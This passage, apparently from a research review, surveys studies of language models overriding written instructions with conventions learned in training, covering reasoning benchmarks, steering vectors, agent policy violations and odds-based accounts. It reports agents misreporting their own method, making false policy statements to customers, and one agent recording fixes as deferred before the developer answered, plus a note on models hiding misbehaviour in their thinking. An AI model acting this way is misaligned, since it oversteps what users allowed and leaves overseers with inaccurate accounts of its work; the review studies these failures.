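These shares understate how often models ignored the instruction, because they apparently include prompts in which the instruction suited the question. If Tan and colleagues used the three instructions equally often, two-thirds of the prompts contained a conflict, and models used the suitable kind in about 65% of those ($43.5 / 66.7$) and the instructed kind in about 28%. On the same assumption, a model that ignored the instruction and always used the suitable kind would still seem to comply in a third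 of its responses. OLMo 3 7B complied barely more often than that, at 39%, while Llama 3.1 8B complied in 65.1%. Size did not reliably predict compliance, as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 complied less often than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

Some of this isn't strictly override. The induction prompt instructs the model to infer a general rule from a set of observations, but the model receives a list of premises and a claim to check. It's hard to see how anyone could follow the instruction faithfully with that input, and a person who tried might also end up deducing the answer.

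On the deduction questions, models were much less accurate when they followed an unsuitable instruction. Qwen3-32B got 53% right when it complied and 81% when it used deduction anyway. The gap was small or absent on two of the other three sets of questions. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of complying, because the questions on which models complied may have differed from those on which they didn't.

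The instruction had a smaller effect on accuracy, presumably because models often ignored it. Qwen3-32B answered 85.6% of the deduction questions correctly when the prompt asked for deduction, 83.4% when it asked for induction, and 81.9% when it asked for abduction. OLMo 3.1 32B dropped more, from 76.9% to 62.9% with the induction prompt.

Some responses also misdescribed the method they used. Tan and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to use abduction to decide whether Montana is home to the city of Missoula. The response repeated a phrase from the prompt, describing its task as finding the "most probable and simplest hypothesis", but then deduced the answer from a premise that lists Missoula among Montana's cities. A reader who checked only for the vocabulary of abduction would wrongly conclude that the model had complied.

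None of the six open-weight models in the study used a thinking mode, so the results concern the reasoning they wrote in their answers. Like the riddles, these results show that non-reasoning models can also replace a prescribed method.

#### Changing the model's activations

Tan and colleagues also examined the open-weight models' activations, the numbers that each layer computes as it processes text. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the instructed kind of reasoning from these numbers. The probes were almost always right, even when the response used a different kind. This makes it unlikely that the models had lost the instruction. But a probe can detect information that the model never uses, and we would expect some trace of the instruction because it came just before the question.

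They then tried to increase compliance directly. They collected pairs of responses, one that complied and one that didn't, with the same instruction and the same correctness. The average difference between the activations gives a steering vector:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(q,\,r_p,\,r_n)\in D}\left(a_L(q, r_p) - a_L(q, r_n)\right)$$

Here $D$ is the set of pairs, $q$ is the question, $r_p$ and $r_n$ are the compliant and non-compliant responses, and $a_L$ is the activation at layer $L$. As the model writes a new response, the method adds $\mu v$ to its activations at every token. A larger $\mu$ pushes harder towards compliance, and a negative $\mu$ pushes away from it.

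Steering toward compliance raised it by up to 29%. In OLMo 3 7B, the least compliant model, this worked even when the instruction didn't suit the question. But on questions about the most likely explanation for a story, where the instruction to use abduction was a good match, stronger steering made the model less accurate. Tan and colleagues attribute the drop to the model no longer putting its answer inside the required tags, so it followed one instruction at the expense of another. Steering away from compliance improved accuracy with all three instructions, and the model more often answered without written reasoning.

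### Instructions about the thinking itself

A user can also give instructions about the thinking that comes before the answer. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) paired each of 300 maths, science and common-sense questions with one of six rules for that thinking: use a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, use JSON (a structured data format), write only in capitals, or avoid commas. For comparison, they asked models to apply the same rules to an explanation in the answer.

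Six open-weight reasoning models followed the rules in 15.6% of cases when the rules applied to the thinking and 57.3% when they applied to the answer. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did best on both, with 25.0% and 78.7%. The results varied greatly by rule. DeepSeek-R1 always thought in the requested language, but no model ever wrote its thinking in JSON or capitals. The word-limit scores should be compared with a baseline of about 20%, because Kwon and colleagues set the limit so that about a fifth of responses would meet it without any instruction.

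Models also complied less on harder sets of questions. When Kwon and colleagues told a model that its thinking had broken the rule and let it try again, compliance rose by about 17 percentage points on average but stayed below 45% for every model. Much of the gain was on the word limit, and models often think less on a second attempt anyway.

Training also improved compliance, but it reduced accuracy. Kwon and colleagues took samples of GPT-OSS-20B's thinking, rewrote them to follow the rules, and trained the model on 238 of the results. Its compliance rose from 11% to 27%, while its accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%. After training on another 715 examples, compliance reached 44% and accuracy dropped to 68%. The first round alone raised compliance with the capitals rule from zero to 35%. Since the model needed so few examples, it probably had most of the ability already, and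 its original score of zero seems to reflect habit more than inability.

*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* also found that models comply less with instructions about their thinking than with instructions about their answers. The researchers welcome this because a model that can't easily control its thinking is less able to hide signs of misbehaviour there.

The rules in *ReasonIF* concern the language, length and layout of a model's thinking. A model that can't think in capitals might still follow a team's instruction to read every merged change before writing a changelog. The team could check the model's log of actions to see whether it did.

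### Agents that skip a step and still succeed

One anecdote comes from a software developer's article for O'Reilly, a technology publisher. The developer was using Anthropic's Claude Cowork to manage work on an open-source project. There was no deadline, and the developer had decided that every known fix would go into the current release, version 1.5.6. Over about six weeks, the agent suggested more than a dozen times that some fixes could wait for a later version. In one message it quoted the developer's rule accurately but also listed items as "Acceptable to defer to v1.5.7", a version nobody had planned. Another time it asked whether to defer two items and recorded them as deferred before the developer could reply. A separate agent with its own context made similar proposals.

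Moving leftover work to the next release is common in software projects, so the agent may well have followed that convention instead of the project's rule. But the article doesn't report how often the agent followed the rule, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. Most of the incidents were also proposals the developer could reject, which makes them less serious than a silent override.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured something similar on a larger scale using τ-bench, a simulation in which agents handle customer requests for an airline and a shop under written policies. The benchmark mainly scores the outcome, such as whether the right booking is cancelled. Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 check each successful attempt for policy violations. It found at least one in about 27% of GPT-5's own successes and 78% of Mistral-Large-3's on the airline tasks.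 On the shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3 had a success rate of 68%, compared with 61% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Counting only successes without violations reversed their order, with Mistral-Large-3 at 16% and Kimi K2 Thinking at 27%.

Besides skipped procedures, those figures include attempts in which the agent misreported a price, misstated a policy or left a customer's question unanswered. In airline attempts that succeeded despite violations, 35% of GPT-5's violations were actions that broke a policy, and another 30% were false statements about policy. A small misstatement also disqualifies an attempt just as a forbidden refund does. The judging seems sound, since a manual review of all 131 flagged airline cases confirmed about 94% of them.

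What counts as the procedure isn't always clear either. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a test in which a simulated airline customer asks Claude 3.5 Sonnet to find and cancel duplicate bookings. The agent cancels the right two and gets full marks from the benchmark. AgentPex, the paper's tool for checking agents' logs, gives it 85 out of 100. It deducts points for four messages in which the agent both wrote to the customer and called a tool, which the airline's instructions forbid. It also deducts points because the agent didn't look up the bookings again to confirm the cancellations. That step comes from a plan that AgentPex generated from the task and isn't in the quoted policy rules, so skipping it may be careless but doesn't override an instruction.

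#### Who needs the right procedure?

The airline customer got the correct bookings cancelled and probably wouldn't care how, but the airline has more reason to care. As Sharma and colleagues point out, a tool can fail without reporting an error, and an agent that never checks will then tell a customer that a flight is cancelled when it isn't. Skipping the check makes no difference on the many occasions when the tool works, so the problem can go undetected for a long time if only outcomes are scored. An auditor who has to confirm that the airline checks its cancellations needs a record of the checks, not just a list of correct bookings.

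In teaching, the method may be what students are meant to learn. Suppose a teacher asks a model for a worked solution to a quadratic equation by completing the square, and the model uses the quadratic formula. The roots are correct, but the solution doesn't show students how to complete the square.

Research falls somewhere in between. If a team's published plan names one statistical test and its agent runs a more common one, both tests may support the same conclusion. But another team that follows the plan will get different numbers and won't know why. The agent could prevent most of this harm by reporting the switch, because the first team could then rerun the analysis or correct its description. The error is harder to find if the agent names the planned test while running the other, much as Llama 3.3 named abduction while using deduction.

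Sometimes the person giving the instruction cares only about the answer. Someone who asks for induction on a deduction question may have chosen the wrong method, and Qwen3-32B's scores suggest that following the instruction would make a wrong answer more likely. A model that uses deduction and mentions the change serves that person better than one that complies. The instruction alone often doesn't show whether the method matters, so a team that needs a particular procedure should say why. The changelog team could explain that it wants the model to read the code because developers' titles are sometimes wrong.

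## Does reasoning make overriding more or less likely?

The evidence is mixed on whether thinking leads to more overrides. Thinking mostly helped on *Inverse IFEval*. But it made Qwen3 much worse at the altered problems Jang and colleagues used to study reasoning rigidity, and deleting earlier thinking halved the failures in Ronacher's edit-tool case.

A reasoning model can differ from an ordinary one in three ways, and each calls for a different comparison:

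- It writes thinking before its answer. Running the same model with thinking on and off isolates the effect of that text.
- It has had extra training in reasoning, which could change its answers even when it doesn't think. Comparing a model before and after this training, without thinking either time, isolates the training.
- It is often newer and more capable. Comparing models of different sizes from one family, again without thinking, comes closest to isolating capability.

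Many published comparisons change two or three of these at once.

### Prompting models to think

The best-known evidence that reasoning hurts instruction following comes from Li and colleagues, who reported results for 15 models in May 2025. The version published later that year at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, covered more than 20.

In the earlier version, each model responded to every prompt twice, once directly and once after being told to reason step by step. Li and colleagues scored only the final answer. The prompts came from IFEval and ComplexBench. ComplexBench has 1,150 longer instructions whose constraints can depend on one another, and a model that breaks one constraint automatically fails any that depend on it.

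Accuracy fell on IFEval for 13 of the 14 models prompted this way, and on ComplexBench for all 14. The table gives the percentage of constraints that each of six of these models met.

| Model | IFEval, direct | IFEval, prompted to think | ComplexBench, direct | ComplexBench, prompted to think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 60.2 |
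| Mixtral-8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 58.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 67.5 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 |

Li and colleagues also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its own thinking mode, which Anthropic had trained it to use. It scored 90.2% on IFEval, 0.4 points below its direct answers, or about three constraints out of more than 800. Llama-3-8B lost 16 points when prompted to think. Claude 3.7 also scored 90.2% when prompted to think, so its smaller loss probably has more to do with the model than with the kind of thinking. ComplexBench gives slightly more support to the idea that training a model to think reduces the harm, since Claude 3.7 scored 69.0% in its thinking mode and 67.0% when prompted.

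The other trained model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 83.3% on IFEval, compared with 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3. R1 had further training as well as thinking text, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

Li and colleagues then examined the IFEval prompts and more than 1,000 from ComplexBench by hand. Thinking helped models produce a required structure, such as valid JSON, and follow unusual rules about words or letters, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when a model planned the content carefully but neglected a simple rule, such as a word limit or a ban on capitals. It also hurt when a model added something well-meant that the rules excluded, such as an English translation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language. These additions look most like overrides, because assistants usually explain and translate.

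### Do models pay less attention to the instruction?

Li and colleagues suggest that thinking draws a model's attention away from the constraints. As a model generates each token, every layer assigns weights to the tokens before it, and tokens with larger weights have more influence on what comes next. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to find the words in each prompt that stated a constraint. Constraint attention is the average weight on those words:

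$$\alpha^{(l,t)} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} a_j^{(l,t)}$$

Here $C$ is the set of constraint tokens, and $a_j^{(l,t)}$ is the weight that layer $l$ gives to token $j$ at step $t$. (Each layer computes several sets of weights in parallel, and $a_j^{(l,t)}$ is their average.) They averaged this over the set $A$ of steps that produce the answer, then subtracted the result with thinking from the result without it:

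$$\bar{\beta}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A}\alpha^{(l,t)}, \qquad \Delta\beta = \bar{\beta}_{\text{direct}} - \bar{\beta}_{\text{thinking}}$$

$\Delta\beta$ was positive in most cases, which means that the model paid less attention to the constraints after thinking. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, this drop in attention was larger on average when thinking reduced compliance than when it improved compliance.

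Some of this drop is arithmetic, because the attention weights at each step add up to 1 across all the text so far, and thinking adds tokens to that text. If a model divided its attention evenly, each token of a 100-token prompt would have a weight of 0.01 at the start of a direct answer and 0.002 after 400 tokens of thinking. Attention to the constraints would fall by the same proportion as attention to the rest of the prompt.

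The larger drop in attention to the constraints in the worse answers is harder to explain this way, because Li and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between the length of the thinking and compliance. But the drop is only correlated with worse answers. None of their remedies changes the attention weights directly, so we can't tell whether more attention to the constraints would have prevented the failures.

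### Four remedies

Li and colleagues tried four ways to recover the lost accuracy:

- **Worked examples.** They put three or four past failures in the prompt, each with corrected thinking and a corrected answer. This helped some models slightly but cut Llama-3-8B's IFEval score from 59.0% to 36.8%.
- **Self-reflection.** The model reviewed its thinking and answer in a second pass and revised them if necessary. Scores rose for 11 of 14 models on IFEval but fell for 10 of 14 on ComplexBench.
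- **Letting the model choose.** The model decided from the instruction whether to think. This helped 10 of 14 models on IFEval and all of them on ComplexBench, although models often chose to think when it didn't help.
- **A trained classifier.** A second model, trained separately for each model tested, predicted whether thinking would help. It improved nearly every score and raised Llama-3-8B to 69.7% on IFEval.

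These gains are relative to the scores with prompted thinking, and the classifier looks much less useful when compared with direct answers. On IFEval, ten of the 13 models listed still scored lower with the classifier than when they answered directly, so for most of them it would have been simpler not to ask for thinking. One of the ten was Llama-3-8B, which scored 75.2% without thinking.

Self-reflection did better in the stronger models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 92.1% and DeepSeek-V3 reached 88.3%, both higher than when they answered directly. For simple rules, having a strong model check a finished answer may work better than having it think beforehand, though it requires a second pass.

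### Longer thinking on maths problems

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a benchmark that adds one to three constraints to each of 420 maths problems, which range from primary-school exercises to competition questions. The constraints, which resemble those in IFEval, include answering in Chinese, using no commas and ending with an exact phrase. Qwen3-14B did best of the 23 reasoning models tested, meeting every constraint in 50.7% of its responses.

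For three of the models, Fu and colleagues sorted the responses into six groups by length of thinking and found that compliance fell as the thinking grew longer. This doesn't show that length was the cause, because harder problems may lead to both longer thinking and more broken constraints.

They therefore ran a more direct test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on R1's output. Each time the model was about to stop thinking, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. As they increased the number of additions from two to eight, the model met steadily fewer constraints. The problems stayed the same, so difficulty can't explain the decline. But a model forced to continue may behave differently from one that would have kept thinking anyway, which could be why Li and colleagues found no effect of length.

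One possible cause is that long thinking puts more text between the instruction and the answer. To test this, Fu and colleagues added "Wait" and repeated the constraints at the end of the thinking. Qwen3-32B then met all the constraints in 59.3% of responses, up from 43.8%, but its share of correct solutions fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. For the small R1 model, full compliance rose from 17.1% to 21.7% and correct solutions fell from 31.7% to 22.4%.

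Fu and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between reasoning and obedience. The third model they tested, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, doesn't fit that explanation well. After the repetition, it met 33.1% of individual constraints, up from 32.3%, but its correct solutions fell from 51.9% to 30.0%. Because compliance barely improved, the interruption itself may have caused much of the drop in accuracy. Reporting accuracy with "Wait" alone would have helped to settle this.

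### One model with thinking on and off

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) is the clearest test of thinking text. It compares nine models on IFEval with thinking switched on and off, using the same prompts and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). With thinking on, the share of prompts where a model met all the constraints fell by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points for the five Qwen3 models. It rose by 1.5 to 3.3 points for three of the four Hunyuan models, made by the Chinese company Tencent, and didn't change for the fourth.

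Although these averages are small, between 10% and 24% of prompts switched from pass to fail or from fail to pass, depending on the model. In pooled results for the Qwen3 models, thinking raised compliance by 5.3 points on five kinds of constraint that require counting or planning, such as a word total or a set number of placeholders. It lowered compliance by 8.5 points on nine kinds that require an exact form, such as no commas, all lowercase, a fixed closing phrase, or an exact copy of the request.

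Senthil Kumar formed these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the split in Qwen3 partly reflects how the groups were chosen. Hunyuan is a better test because the groups were already fixed. All four Hunyuan models improved on the counting and planning constraints, by 10.6 to 20.1 points, and got worse on the exact-form constraints, by 5.3 to 9.6 points.

Much of the loss on exact-form constraints seems to come from changes in answer length. A longer answer has more places for a stray comma. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. This comparison leaves out the answers whose length thinking changed most, so it can't fully separate the effect of length from the effect of thinking itself.

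In the changelog example, "oldest entry first" is a rule about overall structure, and thinking might help a model follow it. "Full sentences without bullets" has to hold in every entry, which makes it more like the exact-form constraints. If so, the same thinking that helps the model order the entries correctly could also lead it to use bullets.

A model that breaks a rule may still have considered it. Senthil Kumar scored how closely any passage of the thinking matched each constraint. For counting and planning constraints, this score had almost no correlation with compliance (about 0.02). The average score was highest in the 39 cases where thinking turned a pass into a fail. The model could have weighed the rule and rejected it, or tried to follow it and miscounted. The score measures only relevance, so it can't be used to tell which happened.

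Newer open models also show mixed results. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B and Google's Gemma4-31B on tasks that involve manipulating individual characters. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6 was more accurate with thinking off. Gemma4 scored about the same with thinking on or off on four tasks where its scores were close to the maximum.

Turning off a model's thinking mode may not stop its reasoning completely, however. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) examines how models keep reasoning in the visible answer after the mode is off. It compares progressively stronger ways to prevent this, the strongest of which is to start the model's answer with "The answer is". If a model still reasons with thinking off, an on/off comparison will understate the effect of thinking.

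### Effort settings in the newest models

The strongest current models usually do simple tasks more reliably when they think more. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 families of four closely related tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture or editing a string of letters. At least three of four people solved the first task in each family, but every task had been too hard for at least one earlier model. The main score is the chance that a model gets all four tasks in a family right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The table compares scores at low effort and at the highest effort tested for seven of the models.

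| Model | Low effort (%) | Highest effort (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 74.3 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 86.8 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 63.1 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35.3 | 67.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.1 | 63.0 |

Most of these tasks test vision, arithmetic or reasoning. Only 13 of the 136 families test strict formatting rules or prohibitions that go against a model's natural output. Kelly and colleagues place those 13 in a group of 40 that also covers sorting, calculation and similar work. Gemini 4 Carbon's score on that group rose from 55.1% at low effort to 97.5% at high effort, but the other 27 families could account for all the gain.

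At the highest effort, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% across the 40 families. Even if all its failures were in the 13 instruction families, it would have scored about 95% on those. So a model can think before answering and still follow short, unusual instructions reliably.

Models still sometimes give the familiar answer. Claude Fable 5.2, acting as a judge, attributed about 8% of the 18 models' wrong answers to solving the well-known version of a puzzle or accepting a false premise. That is less than 1% of all their responses, though most of the tasks have no well-known version. Kelly and colleagues classified errors only at the highest effort, so these figures don't show whether extra thinking made these mistakes more or less common.

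### Everyday words read literally

Thinking can also change how a model interprets an instruction. Someone who hears "Some boys play" usually concludes that not all of them do, although in strict logic "some" allows for "all". People also often take "A or B" to mean "not both". In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept each model's weights fixed, varied how much it thought, and asked it what the speaker meant.

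Thinking made 30 of 40 open models read "some", "or" or both more literally. In Qwen3-32B, it reduced the everyday readings of "some" and "or" by 51 and 47 percentage points. In GPT-5, high effort reduced them by 21 and 19 points compared with minimal effort. DeepSeek-V4, however, read "some" less literally with more thinking. Thinking also made Claude Sonnet 4.6 read "some" less literally when the choices were yes and no, but slightly more literally when it had three choices, so the effect also depends on the question format.

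To see when the reading changed, Kou and colleagues stopped the model's thinking at different points and made it answer. Qwen3-8B gave the everyday reading of "some" 35.8% of the time with no thinking and 52.0% after 128 tokens, but only 1.1% when it finished thinking. It typically started with the everyday reading and then reasoned its way to a different one. Taking the answer after 128 tokens raised its accuracy on one set of these questions from 1.2% to 20.5%.

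In one sense, this is the opposite of an override, because the everyday reading is the convention and thinking moves the model towards what the words strictly say. But strict logic is also a convention in mathematics and programming, which feature heavily in reasoning training, so the model may be replacing one familiar reading with another. Either way, it can misread the user. Kou and colleagues give the example of an assistant that takes "some of the tests failed" to allow that all of them did. Thinking did improve inferences that depend on context, such as those about figurative language, where Qwen3-8B gained 10.7 points.

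### What reasoning training changes

Kou and colleagues also tested OLMo-3, an open model whose developers released versions from each stage of its training. The table shows how often each version gave the everyday reading when it answered without thinking first.

| Training stage | "Some" means "not all" (%) | "Or" means "not both" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 75.6 | 74.7 |
| After training on examples of thinking | 39.7 | 50.5 |
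| After training on preferred answers | 53.8 | 48.5 |
| After 100 steps of reinforcement learning | 47.4 | 51.5 |
| After 500 steps | 41.0 | 50.5 |
| After 1,375 steps (final) | 32.1 | 42.4 |

None of these answers involved thinking, so the change must come from training. Most of it appeared when the model learned from examples of thinking. Reinforcement learning on maths without those examples left the reading of "some" at 78.2%.

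After the training on preferred answers, thinking reduced the everyday reading of "some" by 32.1 points. In the final model, thinking reduced it by only 2.6 points, because the literal reading had become much more common even without thinking. Testing only the final model with thinking on and off would have missed that shift, so a small difference between the two settings doesn't show that reasoning training had no effect.

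The pattern doesn't hold for every model. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on R1's thinking gave the everyday reading of "some" 85.9% of the time, compared with 41.0% for the original. In Tülu-3, an ordinary assistant model, the literal reading became dominant during training on preferred answers. How a model is trained seems to matter more than whether it is a reasoning model.

To test how reasoning training affects compliance with instructions, Fu and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 models on maths and retested them on MathIF. Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter general model met all the constraints in 16.0% of responses. That fell to 7.9% after training on examples of thinking, and to 10.5% after reinforcement learning alone. With a small extra reward for marking off the thinking from the answer, it fell only to 14.5%. The other three models started at 10% or below and lost at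 most about two percentage points.

These trained models also wrote out their reasoning before they answered, so the results combine the effects of the training and the written reasoning. A second experiment varied how long a model could write during reinforcement learning. The small R1 model started at 17.1% and finished at 19.0% with a limit of 1,000 tokens and 14.3% with a limit of 8,000. The difference is 20 responses out of 420, and scores didn't decline steadily across the two limits in between. On a separate set of maths tests, the model got 39.8% correct with the longer limit and 28.7% with the shorter one.

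Fu and colleagues rewarded correct solutions but not compliance with the constraints, so training did little to keep the model following them. *ImpRIF* (2026) instead trains models to reason about how the constraints in an instruction depend on one another, and reports that this helps them follow complex instructions.

### How much is general capability?

Farajidizaji and Raina provide the best evidence, because their multiple-choice tests gave models no chance to reason before answering. They took each model's answer from the probabilities it gave to A, B, C and D as its first token. Even so, the largest Qwen3.5 model nearly always picked a wrong option when told to, while the smallest usually kept giving the right one. A more capable model can therefore drop a strong habit without any reasoning.

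Size matters less when the model also has a hard problem to solve. On MathIF, Qwen3-14B followed instructions better than Qwen3-32B, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 did slightly better than a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's thinking. The last two models also differ in training, but the results show that a larger reasoning model doesn't necessarily follow instructions better.

### Why the results disagree

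The kind of instruction explains much of the disagreement. With the same weights, turning on thinking lowered Qwen3-32B's score by about 2 points on IFEval and about 30 on Jang and colleagues' altered puzzles. A rule such as "use no commas" applies to the answer, and the model can use its thinking to draft and check that answer. With an altered puzzle, the thinking can drift towards the well-known solution to the original. On this evidence, thinking is riskiest when an instruction changes a task that the model has seen solved many times, which is also when a convention is strongest.

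The age of the models explains some of the rest. The large losses that Li and colleagues found came from asking models that weren't trained to think at length, such as Llama-3-8B, to reason step by step. Those results are now mainly of historical interest, because current reasoning models have that training. MathIF's scores are also out of date as a guide to the best models. Fu and colleagues published the work at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026, but they tested models from 2025 or earlier, many of them small.

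Other findings do carry over to recent models. Thinking still makes Qwen3.8-27B read "or" more literally, by 22 points, and the models that Kelly and colleagues tested still sometimes solve the familiar version of a puzzle. The split between planning and exact form has held in two model families, but Senthil Kumar didn't test any of the strongest current models, so we don't know whether it applies to them.

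## Why does a convention learned in training outweigh a written instruction?

Models that answer without thinking also override instructions, so thinking can't be the only cause. Whether a model overrides an instruction must also depend on how strongly training established the convention, compared with how strongly the instruction counters it.

### The odds of complying

Suppose a model is about to write a date in the changelog. Let $r$ be the requested form (17/07/2026), $c$ the conventional form (2026-07-17) and $I$ the team's instruction. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new information, gives the odds of the requested form over the conventional one:

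$$\frac{P(r \mid I)}{P(c \mid I)} = \frac{P(r)}{P(c)} \times \frac{P(I \mid r)}{P(I \mid c)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which compare how often the model would write each form without the instruction. The second measures the instruction's strength and is large if instructions like this one often come before day-first dates and almost never before ISO dates.

Suppose that without the instruction, the model writes one day-first date for every 99 ISO dates. If the instruction multiplies the odds by 400, they become 400 to 99, or about 4 to 1, and the model complies about 80% of the time. But a changelog with 20 entries has 20 dates, and if the model chooses each format independently, it gets all 20 right only about 1% of the time.

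| Factor | One entry complies | All 20 entries comply |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 80% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 82% |
| 200,000 | 99.95% | 99% |

These numbers are invented, and the assumption of independence is probably false, because a model that has written one date will tend to repeat its form. Real files would then be entirely right or entirely wrong more often than the table implies. With a factor of 400, the chance of a fully compliant file would be between 1% and 80%.

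The equation describes a model's behaviour, not its internal workings. It also fits any result, since we can always calculate the factor by dividing the odds with the instruction by the odds without it. We can use it to make predictions only if the factor stays roughly the same across conventions. In that case, equally clear instructions should fail more often against stronger conventions.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports a similar test with facts. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 450 questions, such as who directed a certain film. Each model then saw a sentence giving a different answer, introduced as a new source that disagreed. Wikipedia page views served as a rough measure of how often each subject appeared in training. Claude switched to the new answer for 95.3% of the least-viewed third of subjects and 71.7%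 of the most-viewed third, so the odds of switching fell from about 20 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1. Across the five models, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of page views lowered those odds by 31% to 40%, although the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash was not robust.

So better-known facts are harder to displace, as the odds account predicts. But the model's earlier answer, which was also in the conversation, had a large effect too. When the models saw the contradicting sentence without having answered first, four of the five followed it at least 94% of the time, even for the best-known subjects.

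A clear instruction also made the prior almost irrelevant. In a smaller test, Jeripity Venkata told five models to answer based only on the document. Whenever they gave either the document's answer or the one from their own knowledge, they gave the document's. The opposite instruction, to ignore the document and use their own knowledge, worked well on the three closed models, which followed the document only 6% to 12% of the time. Llama 4 Maverick still followed it 51% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%. How well an instruction works therefore depends on the model as well as the wording.

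### When two instructions cancel out

If a prompt contains two contradictory instructions of equal strength, their factors cancel and the prior odds decide. Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, measured this in six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory rules, such as all capitals against all lowercase, or at least ten sentences against fewer than five. With both rules in the user's message and neither given priority, they calculated each model's constraint bias:

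$$CB = \frac{R_{c_1} - R_{c_2}}{R_{c_1} + R_{c_2}}$$

$R_{c_1}$ and $R_{c_2}$ are the shares of responses that follow each rule, averaged over both orders. A bias of zero means no preference, and 0.5 means the model follows the first rule three times as often as the second. Many of the biases were larger than 0.5. All six models favoured lowercase over capitals, more sentences over fewer, and leaving out certain keywords over including them. Other preferences varied by model, with Qwen 7B strongly favouring answers under 50 words and Llama 8B favouring answers over 300.

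Geng and colleagues then gave one rule priority by putting it in the system prompt. On average, the models followed that rule in only 10% to 46% of responses, depending on the model, although they followed a single rule 75% to 91% of the time when nothing contradicted it. Many of the biases persisted whichever rule had priority. Telling the models to always follow the system rule helped, but the best result was still only 63.8%, for GPT-4o on simple prompts.

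They also tried showing each rule's importance through the status of its source instead of the system prompt. They wrote that a chief executive required one rule and an intern the other, or that 90% of experts endorsed one of them. They conclude that such cues influence models more than the system prompt does, but the effect is less consistent than that suggests. Each rule had the higher-status source half the time, so a model that ignored the attribution would follow that source 50% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the chief executive only 32.4% of the time. Expert consensus was the only cue that all three tested models followed more than 60% of the time.

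These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Some biases may also reflect how easy an instruction is to follow more than convention, since a model can leave out the word "awesome" without doing anything.

### When a common pattern beats a stated fact

A familiar pattern can also outweigh a fact in the prompt. *BrainBench* (Tang, March 2026) contains 100 short questions whose obvious answer is wrong. In one, a boat needs repair at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the question is whether to walk or sail there. People usually walk 100 metres, but the boat has to get to the dock, so the answer is to sail.

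Of the eight models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking scored highest, at 80.3%, and GPT-4o scored 39.7%. Questions like the boat one were among the hardest. Models averaged 40% on them, and GPT-4o got none right. Tang argues that models default to the most common pattern, in this case that people walk short distances. That fits the odds account, because the word "repair" raises the odds of "sail" only if the model works out that the boat must make the trip. But Tang didn't measure how common any of these patterns are in training text, or test how well people do on the questions.

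Thinking raised the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by about three points each, but the large swings between categories are unreliable. Tang describes ten runs of each question but counts 300 responses per model, which is three runs. With five questions per category, Opus 4.6's 20-point drop in one category amounts to three of 15 answers.

Newer models do better. GPT-5.4 scored 70.7% without thinking, 31 points more than GPT-4o, and stronger models have since replaced both. The models Kelly and colleagues tested also rarely gave the familiar answer, though most of those tasks don't have a familiar answer.

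Sometimes a model compromises between the prompt and what it would otherwise have answered. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given* (2026), eight models estimated sizes and speeds in videos using a scale stated in the prompt. Making the stated scale ten times larger should have made the answers ten times larger, but in half of the models they typically grew only about fivefold. All eight models responded least to the scale on ordinary internet footage, and seven responded most, or tied for most, on clips with the background removed. Familiar scenery may have pulled the answers towards real-life sizes, although ordinary footage could also be harder to measure. The odds equation doesn't cover compromises like this, because it compares only two outputs.

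### Do larger models hold on to conventions more tightly?

Two studies from 2023 suggest opposite conclusions. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models examples with swapped labels, such as positive film reviews marked "negative", and asked them to label a new review. A model that follows the examples will call a glowing review "negative", so its accuracy against the true labels should fall below 50%. Small models hardly changed their answers. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, then one of OpenAI's largest models, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it usually followed the swapped labels.

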